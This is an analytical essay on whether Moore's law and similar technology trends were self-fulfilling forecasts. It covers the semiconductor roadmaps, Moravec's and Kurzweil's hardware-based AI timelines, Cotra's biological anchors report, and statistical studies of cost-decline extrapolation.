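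Profit and rivalry could also have produced much the same spending without a forecast. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) compares chip making to selling land. Finished silicon had sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as Moore had been in the business. If each generation doubles the number of components in a given area, a company one generation behind needs twice the area for the same circuit, and so pays about twice as much to make it. Its chips are also slower. Moore calls this combination "competitively catastrophic". Companies had a strong reason to avoid it whether or not anyone had published a growth rate. A forecast gives them a date by which their rivals are likely to be ready, which they would otherwise have to guess.

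Intel stopped making DRAM when it saw no obvious prospect of profit, even though Moore's law predicted that chips would keep improving. In the mid-1980s, during an industry slump, Intel had developed a one-megabit DRAM chip that was among the best available, but to sell it in large numbers it would have had to spend about $400 million on new facilities. Moore, who had made the original forecast, was then Intel's chief executive. According to Tuomi, he later recalled that nobody was making money on memory or had any obvious prospect of doing so, which made the decision not to invest "very easy". Other companies continued the trend.

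Wally Rhines, the former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the steady pace of Moore's law to the learning curve found in most manufacturing industries, Bits&Chips reports. In its usual form, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. According to Moore, the industry more than doubled its cumulative output of transistors every year for a period in the 1970s. If the total doubles each year and each doubling cuts the cost by, for example, 30%, costs fall by 30% a year, which is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. This explanation does not depend on anyone having forecast the trend. Expectations could still play a part, because companies build more factories when they expect to sell more chips, but these are expectations about sales rather than about the trend itself.

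The record for these years supports the modest claim that the trend gave companies a common idea of what the next memory chip would be, and that companies that were late lost out to competitors. By the mid-1980s people in the industry had begun to identify this pace with Moore's law. That was after the 64K race, so the name cannot have kept the race on schedule.

### The roadmap years: from the 1990s to 2016

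In the 1990s the industry turned Moore's law into a written plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, published the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* in 1994 and 1997. An international roadmap followed, with its last edition in 2016. Lécuyer writes that Moore and his closest associates established both. Intel could keep pace with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so it had a strong interest in telling them what to aim for.

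Chip makers had also come to rely more on outsiders for research. Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum that Fairchild and Intel had kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range research to larger companies such as IBM. As other chip makers copied them, that research moved to equipment makers, universities, research consortia and governments. These organisations depended on one another but could not see each other's plans.

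The roadmap worked backward from the trend. It assumed that chips would continue to improve at a certain rate and derived the feature sizes that factories would have to print in each future year. Those sizes determined what each machine and material would have to do. The 2001 edition extended to 2016.

Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that factories put on silicon before projecting a circuit pattern onto it. Finer patterns require better coatings, and a chemical company may need years to develop a new one. Raj Gupta, chief executive of Rohm and Haas, a supplier of such materials, described in The Technium how the SIA roadmap set out the performance that chip makers needed "and by which date". With those targets, his company did not have to guess how fast Intel or its rivals would move.

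Chips took years to get from first demonstration to volume production. According to Tuomi, manufacturers demonstrated the one-gigabit DRAM chip in 1997, introduced it as a sample in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003. A supplier that waited for large orders before starting its research would have been years late. Moore described keeping to the international roadmap as "putting the track ahead of the train" in another interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*.

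This is the clearest evidence that a forecast changed what people did. The suppliers were in much the same position as those in the coordination game, and a public date made it safer to go first. Individual engineers also felt the pressure. Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Bell Laboratories, quoted in Kelly's essay, described managers who told a thousand colleagues to double the performance of their microprocessors in 18 months or be fired. But even in his account, the managers were trying to keep up with the competition.

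### Companies could choose a faster pace

Moore's best evidence that the trend influenced the industry is that some companies sped up once they recognised it. For a long time, manufacturers had introduced a new generation of chip-making technology about every three years, each with double the density of the last. Moore writes that nobody explicitly analysed this pace at first. When companies did recognise it, some "changed the slope", as Moore puts it, by moving to a new generation every two years to get ahead.

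Doubling every three years is growth of 26% a year, compared with 41% for doubling every two years. The technology therefore allowed more than one rate of progress, so the properties of silicon did not dictate the pace. If awareness of the trend caused the whole change, it added 15 of the 41 percentage points, which would be substantial amplification.

But the change does not fit the definition of a self-fulfilling forecast very well, because companies saw a forecast of a three-year pace, tried to beat it, and so made it wrong. Whether they also departed from Moore's law itself depends on chip size. Moore's 1975 forecast counted components per chip, which also increase when chips get larger. If chips were growing more slowly by the time of the change, shrinking components faster could have kept the total on Moore's curve. Companies wanted to be early because it was profitable, so rivalry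 is again part of the explanation.

The roadmap and the popular version of Moore's law gave different rates. Tuomi notes that the 2001 roadmap defined the law as a doubling of components every 18 months, but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, that is the difference between a 100-fold and a 10-fold increase. A supplier could not prepare for both, so the dates and specifications in the roadmap's tables must have mattered more than the popular version of the law.

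Tuomi goes further and argues that Moore's law never drove the industry at all. He measured the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors and found the following trends:

| Intel microprocessors | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| First decade, from 1971 | about 22 months, with large irregularities |
| After the introduction of the 80386 family | about 33 months |
| Within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families | about 54 months |

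The last row covers processors from the 1990s, when Intel was promoting the law and helping to run the roadmap. These processors strayed further from the trend than the early ones had, though they should have followed it closely if belief in the law was sustaining it. Transistor counts then rose very fast, to 42 million on the Pentium 4, largely because Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor.

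These figures give good reason to doubt that belief in the law controlled the number of transistors on Intel's processors. They are weaker evidence about the roadmap, which set targets for manufacturing, because a factory can print finer lines on schedule even if designers don't use all the transistors that would fit. Chip makers also beat some of the roadmap's manufacturing targets and missed others, so publishing a date did not guarantee the result.

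### Why steady progress needed more and more research

Keeping the trend steady became much more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much research it took to double the density of chips. It divides the total research spending of chip makers and equipment makers by the pay of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. By 2014 that number was 18 times as high as in the early 1970s, while density was still doubling about every two years. Research effort therefore had to double roughly every ten years to keep the growth rate constant.

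By 2014, each researcher was contributing about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s. If growth is proportional to research effort, as the calculation assumes, an industry that had kept its research at the early 1970s level would have improved density by only about 2% a year by 2014. Moore noticed the same thing at Intel, telling Scientific American in 1997 that advances engineers had once made "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. Intel was spending about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, and he estimated the industry's total at $20–30 billion.

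This rules out the idea that chips improved at a fixed rate regardless of what people spent. The line on the graph stayed straight while research effort rose steeply, and somebody had to decide to pay for that effort every year. But companies may have had reasons other than a shared belief in Moore's law to increase their research so consistently.

That does not follow, because the industry's income was also rising. According to Moore, its annual revenue grew about a hundredfold between 1968 and 2004, though this is not directly comparable with the 18-fold rise in research, which is adjusted for higher pay. A company that spends a constant share of its growing sales on research will spend more each year without consulting any forecast. Better chips bring in new customers, their money pays for more research, and the research leads to better chips. Tuomi stresses that many of these customers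 came from innovations outside the chip industry, including the personal computer and later the World Wide Web.

Showing that belief also mattered would require finding companies that spent more than their expected profits justified because they trusted the trend, or that cut their research when they lost confidence in it. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues show that the trend depended on investment, but not why companies invested.

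### Would the trend have survived a loss of confidence?

Kelly proposes a test of this. If the law held only because people expected it to, respected engineers could end it by announcing that it was over. He thinks this would fail, because one maverick company could push ahead and force the others to follow. Prominent people did predict the law's end. IBM scientists said in 1978 that it had ten years left, and IBM said the same in 1988. Moore himself expected it to end when factories reached 250 nanometres, which they passed in 1997. The trend continued each time. But these predictions are a poor test, since nothing suggests that companies believed them enough to cut their budgets.

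In the late 1970s the chip industry expected photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive alternatives. Those companies evidently thought that components would keep shrinking by some other means, so their belief in the trend affected their spending. But engineers kept improving photolithography, so the alternatives turned out to be unnecessary, and the spending on them was not why the trend held.

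Kelly's maverick would also have found it harder to act alone over time, because a chip maker that depends on dozens of suppliers cannot move to a new generation until their machines and materials are ready. Strong self-fulfilment is most plausible during the roadmap years, when a general loss of confidence among suppliers could have delayed even a company as large as Intel.

Even then, companies could have coordinated without the roadmap. A large chip maker could have paid a supplier in advance, shared the cost of developing a machine or promised to buy a certain number of them. Such arrangements would have been slower to organise and would probably have covered fewer companies, so progress might well have been less regular. Nobody has measured how much slower progress would have been.

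## How did Moravec and Kurzweil turn computing trends into dates for AI?

Moore's law is a forecast about chips and gives no date for AI. To get one, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing power AI needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the human brain as the standard, and Kurzweil did the same. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations per second the brain performs.
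2. Extend the curve of computing per dollar.
3. Read off the year in which a machine at a chosen price matches the brain.
4. Assume that the software will be ready by then or soon after.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared several estimates of the brain's computing power in this way and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

### Moravec's estimate

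Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

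The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all brain tissue computes as much for its size as the retina does, the whole brain does the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible, so the check gives the estimate little support.

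In 1990, a 1 MIPS personal computer cost $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS at the same price takes about 26.6 doublings. That would happen in 2043 if computing per dollar doubled every two years, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, and in about 2017 if it doubled every year. Moravec thought the doubling time had shortened from two years after World War II to about one year in the late 1990s. He forecast that $1,000 computers would match the brain in the 2020s.

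A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a relatively small effect on the date. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing than Moravec thought, the forecast slips by about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That is ten years at one doubling a year, or 20 years at one every two years. Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, a difference of fewer than eight doublings. A poor estimate of the brain can therefore still be good enough to forecast whether AI will arrive this century, but not whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

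The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers released in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second. That is about 52 trillion per $1,000, roughly half of Moravec's figure, without adjusting for inflation since 1998.

Moravec expected AI software to improve as researchers got faster machines, as it had in the past. At 1 MIPS, vision programs could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text became useful at about 10 MIPS and could learn unusual typefaces at 100. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed because he thought existing computers were already powerful enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

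### Who would pay for the computer?

Moravec chose a price of $1,000 for economic reasons. He expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough by about 2008, but thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. AI companies have since spent far more than that on training single models. The spending makes sense because a company can train a model once and run copies of it for millions of customers. Moravec foresaw part of this. He wrote that large computers at a factory would train robots' programs, which manufacturers would then copy into cheaper machines.

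His earlier forecasts had assumed much higher spending:

| When Moravec made the forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories made | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
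| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's ten-year forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme. He was still making it in the late 1970s, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, but no government started such a programme. The forecast could not make itself true because it did not lead anyone to fund the effort. In the 1990s, Moravec made the target a hundred times harder by raising his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold and lowering the computer's target price tenfold. The date hardly moved because the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

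AI researchers did not automatically benefit from cheaper computing either. Between 1960 and 1990, the power of computers in general grew 100,000-fold, but Moravec found that AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS. A 1960 forecast that extended the general trend to AI would therefore have been wrong for 30 years. Each research group had less money and bought cheaper machines, going from million-dollar computers in the 1970s to $10,000 workstations by the mid-1980s. The power available to a typical AI program started to double every year only after 1990, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

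### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) added a theory of why computing should keep improving after Moore's law ends. He argues that engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, so better computers speed up the design of better computers. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it. In his account, any one technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. The approaching limits increase the pressure to develop a replacement, which continues the exponential growth.

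Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century, plotted by speed per $1,000. They span five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used for the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001, so the line curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

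He used this history to reject the idea that Moore's law is only "a set of industry expectations and goals", a description he attributes to Randy Isaac of IBM. A forecast made in 1965 cannot have caused growth that began decades earlier, although it might have influenced later growth.

Kurzweil's mathematical model has three quantities: computing power per dollar (V), knowledge of how to build computers (W) and spending on computing (N). He assumes that power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to all the computing they do:

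V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

If N is constant, V grows exponentially at a fixed rate. If N grows exponentially, as e^(nt), then

growth rate of V = ab · e^(nt)

The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The formula he printed for this case grows more slowly than that, but the curve he fitted to the historical data is a true double exponential.)

All of the acceleration in this model comes from N, which Kurzweil assumes keeps growing. He nevertheless maintains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) that wars and recessions do not disturb the trend. Both can hold for short interruptions, because a few years of lower spending slow the growth of knowledge without destroying any. But if spending stopped growing for good, the acceleration would end.

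The model also assumes that b is constant, so the same amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues found that chip makers needed 18 times as much research to keep the same growth rate, which suggests that b falls over time. In that case, rising spending may only keep growth steady.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second. His fitted curve reaches that speed for $1,000 around 2023, though elsewhere in the 2001 essay he gives 2020. He also assumed that the calculations a brain-like program needs would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which brought the date forward by about six years.

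Kurzweil had already given 2029 as the date for human-level AI in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". The 2029 date leaves six to nine years for software to catch up after the hardware arrives. He expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain in detail and copying its design.

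Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. He also assumed that the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times that much power. Spending $1 billion a year would buy only a million times as much, so the date depends on a forecast of spending as well as of technology. He kept both 2045 and his 2029 date for human-level AI in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

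### Criticisms of the curve

The economist William Nordhaus built an independent series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He confirmed that computing had improved enormously, by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, but he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Moravec's figures also suggest a break. They show a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, or a doubling about every four years, and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, or a doubling about every two years. A single change of pace and a steady acceleration can both fit the data fairly well, but only a steady acceleration implies that growth will keep getting faster.

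Evidence since 2001 supports the critics. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the doubling time for computing per dollar falls from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 years in 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every two years for Nvidia's data-centre chips between 2007 and 2025. At that pace, starting from his curve's level in 2000, $1,000 of computing would reach his figure for the brain in about 2046 instead of 2023. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, found that an expensive desktop computer was about 1,000 times slower than he had forecast for that year. The RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, delivers only about one 400th of his figure for the brain per $1,000 in 32-bit arithmetic.

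Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, objects that nothing grows exponentially for ever. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argues that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an endless exponential. The usual formula for an S-curve shows why this is easy to do. If y is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate, then

growth rate = r(1 − y/K)

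At 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, which is too little to detect in scattered data on old computers. Even at 10% of the ceiling, the slowdown is small. Extending the exponential from there for another ten doublings gives a level about 100 times the ceiling.

Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that a new technology has replaced the old one at least four times. He expects computing to reach the limits set by physics only late this century. Moravec's account of the history of chips gives this reply some support. In the mid-1970s, he writes, experienced engineers listed many reasons why chips would soon stop improving, but research laboratories already had solutions to those problems. Companies then spent enormous sums turning the solutions into products. But four replacements do not guarantee that the next one will be ready in time, and somebody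 has to pay to develop it.

Critics also question how Kurzweil chose his data, especially in charts of milestones from the origin of life to modern inventions. The milestones get closer together toward the present, but people know recent history in more detail and so list more recent events. Kurzweil answered in 2005 by combining 15 lists from different sources, including one by Modis. This shows he did not choose the events to suit his theory, but all 15 lists could still contain too many recent events. The choice of data matters less for his computing graph, because anyone can add a machine and measure its speed and price.

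Kurzweil also limits the law to information technologies, so a slowdown elsewhere does not count against it. He gives razors as an example of a product it doesn't cover. The restriction is reasonable as long as he decides which technologies the law covers before seeing whether they keep improving.

### Kurzweil's track record

Kurzweil made 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By his own count, 115 were entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He therefore claims to have been right 86% of the time. "Essentially correct" includes predictions that he expected to come true within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier scoring of only 108 predictions, in which he counted 102 as entirely or essentially correct.

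Kurzweil scores his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this as true partly because people carried devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. When Fortune (2017) asked him for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised outside assessments of Kurzweil's forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them separately. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 assessors and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

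| Predictions for | Assessed by | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second volunteer group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own accuracy. He thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific. However, nobody scored other people's 1999 forecasts the same way, so it is hard to say how good 30% is. The predictions also overlap, so one mistaken idea about virtual reality counted as several errors. All the assessors agreed that five of the 2019 predictions were false, and all five concerned realistic virtual presence or touch.

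Most of these predictions were guesses about what people would do with computers. A wrong guess about video calls or a correct one about privacy is weak evidence of whether computing per dollar will keep growing. The hardware shortfall is better evidence about the law itself.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's (2020) report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the assumptions about money and software explicit. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute, or total calculation, it would take to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how fast a computer must be to run one.

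Cotra estimated how much computing the training would take by using several comparisons with biology, called anchors. Some started from the size of the brain and how long an AI would have to practise a task before learning whether it had succeeded. Another counted the calculations in all animal brains over the course of evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that her combined estimate covered more than 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. She then estimated when somebody could afford the training. Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report that this date depended on separate forecasts of the price of computing, willingness to spend and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less compute.

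According to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by about 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that this result mostly followed from assuming that Moore's law would continue, and that Cotra had put too little work into her other inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted any comparison with the brain. He expected AI sooner because researchers would probably find a new method if the existing one would take until the 2050s.

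In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computing, but had expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, so the same compute went three times as far each year as the year before. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, or a gain of 68% a year. She reduced this rate because she expected slower progress on broader tasks, and she warned that she had researched this input the least.

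Compute adjusted for better algorithms therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If AI required a trillion times more of it than was available in 2020, reaching that amount would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the actual rate. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median date was 2043. With the measured growth rates, the same model gives 2030.

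Cotra's spending forecast could in principle have influenced the spending it predicted. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was one of her technical advisers. But he already worked in AI when he advised her, and his involvement is not evidence that the report changed anyone's budget.

### How 2029 looks from late 2026

Kurzweil's date no longer looks extreme. In 1998, Moravec wrote that many experienced AI researchers expected fully intelligent machines to take centuries. Alexander says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, apart from those of people who expect existing methods to fail. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates slightly earlier.

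Cotra also found that progress was faster than she had expected. In January 2026, her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published the next month, she reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without humans by the end of 2026, and considered this much more likely within three to five years (2029 to 2031).

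That would still fall short of doing everything a human can do, which includes physical work. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will also have been developed differently from how Kurzweil described. Computing per dollar was hundreds of times lower than he forecast, and developers did not copy designs from brain scans. AI companies made up the difference by improving algorithms and buying far more than $1,000 worth of chips.

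## Do technologies improve steadily when nobody is forecasting them?

If chips improved steadily only because people believed in Moore's law, technologies without a well-known forecast should improve less steadily. In The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues that several such technologies have improved just as steadily. He concludes that the trends come from the technology and that people notice them later.

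### Curves that came before their names

Kelly's main evidence is that some exponential trends began before people recognized them. The amount of data that fits on a square inch of magnetic disk started growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article. The trend got its name, Kryder's law, only about 50 years later, after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing that the cost of DNA sequencing was falling exponentially, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence for this. Kelly also cites Kurzweil's data on computing before 1965.

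A trend can depend on expectations even if nobody has named it. IBM built the first disk drive, and its managers could expect the next one to hold more without a published law. The early disk data rule out only that a public forecast started the growth. In the amplification model, they suggest that b, the growth that would occur without any response to a forecast, is well above zero, but they give no information about r, the strength of that response.

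Kelly's other argument is that technologies improve at different rates under the same financial system. In the examples he collected, performance doubled every 8 to 30 months. Processor power doubled every 21 months and memory density every 16, which over ten years is a 52-fold gain for processors and a 181-fold gain for memory. Kelly attributes the difference to the technologies themselves. The different rates do show that a general faith in progress didn't set a single pace for every technology, but each industry could still have had its own target.

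Kryder gave Kelly a more ordinary reason why so many doubling times are close to two years. A company needs one to two years to design, test and manufacture a new product. Almost any engineer can double performance in that time, but few can improve it fivefold. If he is right, the regularity comes partly from how long companies take to develop products.

These trends might also be side effects of Moore's law, since better computers help engineers in every field. Carlson doubted this for DNA sequencing, where most of the savings came from new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions at once. Kryder also saw no direct link between chips and disks, because their physics and manufacturing differ.

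### Solar cells, batteries and nuclear power

Kelly then asks why believing in a trend does not always make it come true. Investors would have made billions if solar cells had halved in cost every two years, so they had a strong incentive to believe in such a trend. Yet he writes that solar costs had been falling for two decades, but not exponentially, and that the energy density of batteries had grown far more slowly than chip performance.

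Kelly was wrong about solar. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the decline since 1990 at 12% a year, which halves the cost about every five and a half years. Kelly was writing around 2009, after several years in which expensive materials had pushed solar costs up and hidden the longer trend. For batteries, he looked at energy density, which has grown slowly, but lithium-ion battery packs now cost roughly 90% less per kilowatt-hour than in 2010.

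Solar power nevertheless supports Kelly's conclusion in a way he did not foresee. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the few people who extrapolated the trend got little attention, while the large models that researchers use to study climate policy greatly overestimated future solar costs. If the prevailing forecast had determined the rate of progress, solar power would have improved more slowly than it did. However, governments that subsidised solar power were more optimistic, and hoped that larger production would make it cheaper.

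Nuclear power is a better example of optimistic forecasts failing to fulfil themselves. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The cost of nuclear electricity instead rose two- or threefold. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that reactor costs have also risen globally.

Wind power falls in between. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest this is because turbines have grown larger and therefore harder to install, whereas solar panels have stayed about the same size. Both technologies benefited from concern about climate change, so enthusiasm alone does not explain why solar costs fell so much faster.

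### How well do simple extrapolations work?

Kelly went looking for exponential trends, so his examples cannot show how common they are. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used a broader set of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. They had between 10 and 39 years of data on the cost and production of each, and compared six formulas for predicting cost. The two most important were

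Moore-type: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Wright-type: cost = B · x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. The Moore-type formula is a time trend: cost falls by the same percentage every year. The Wright-type formula is an experience curve: cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It is named after Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936.

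Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened later. Wright's formula gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected a forecast of the cost of solar electricity to be off by a factor of about two in 2020 and about five in 2030.

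Farmer and Lafond later modelled progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this equation, y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average change per year (the drift), and n is a random shock. In a random walk, costs continue from wherever the last shock left them, so the effects of shocks add up, whereas a forecaster using an ordinary trend line expects costs to return to the line after a bad year. The rates below are their estimates of μ, converted into percentages.

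| Technology | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

The costs of chips, disks, fibre and beer all tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, though those of chips and disks fell much faster. Most of the data on chemicals come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and end that year, so the book's publication cannot have caused the trends, although the chemical companies may have had their own forecasts.

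The typical size of a forecast error, measured in logarithms, is approximately

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more in longer forecasts. Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with τ about as fast as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, which they explained by good and bad years tending to come in runs.

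Their forecast for solar modules shows how this works. In 2013 a module cost 82 cents per watt of capacity. With a drift of −0.10 a year, the central forecast for 2023 is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

With K at 0.15 and m at 33, the formula gives an error of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33), or 0.54. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to 0.73. A 95% range extends two such errors in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by about 4.3, for a range of 7 cents to about $1.30. For a forecast one year ahead, the factor would have been about 1.4.

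Baumgärtner and Farmer give the actual cost in 2023 as 26 cents per watt in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in 2013 dollars. The forecast was good, but its range was so wide that most plausible outcomes would have fallen inside it. The thousands of hindcasts are much better evidence that the method works, although progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in those that looked more than about 11 years ahead.

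The data show that once a technology has improved for several years, its past rate of improvement is a useful guide to its future rate, whether or not a famous law describes it. Neither dataset shows that technologies improve in general. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize. Technologies that failed early are also likely to be missing, because nobody recorded their costs for long enough.

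### Is it time or experience that lowers costs?

Which formula is right matters for whether forecasts are self-fulfilling. If production lowers costs, expecting lower costs can help bring them about, as with Noyce's early chip prices. But producing more won't change the trend if costs fall with time regardless of production.

Cost data usually cannot separate the two formulas because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10% a year, then cost falls by 27% per doubling, and both rates describe the same data. In general, if cumulative production grows as e^(gt), the Moore-type formula turns into the Wright-type formula with w = m/g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the fitted values of w for the technologies they studied were close to m/g.

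As one would therefore expect, the formulas forecast about equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one missed by a lot, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

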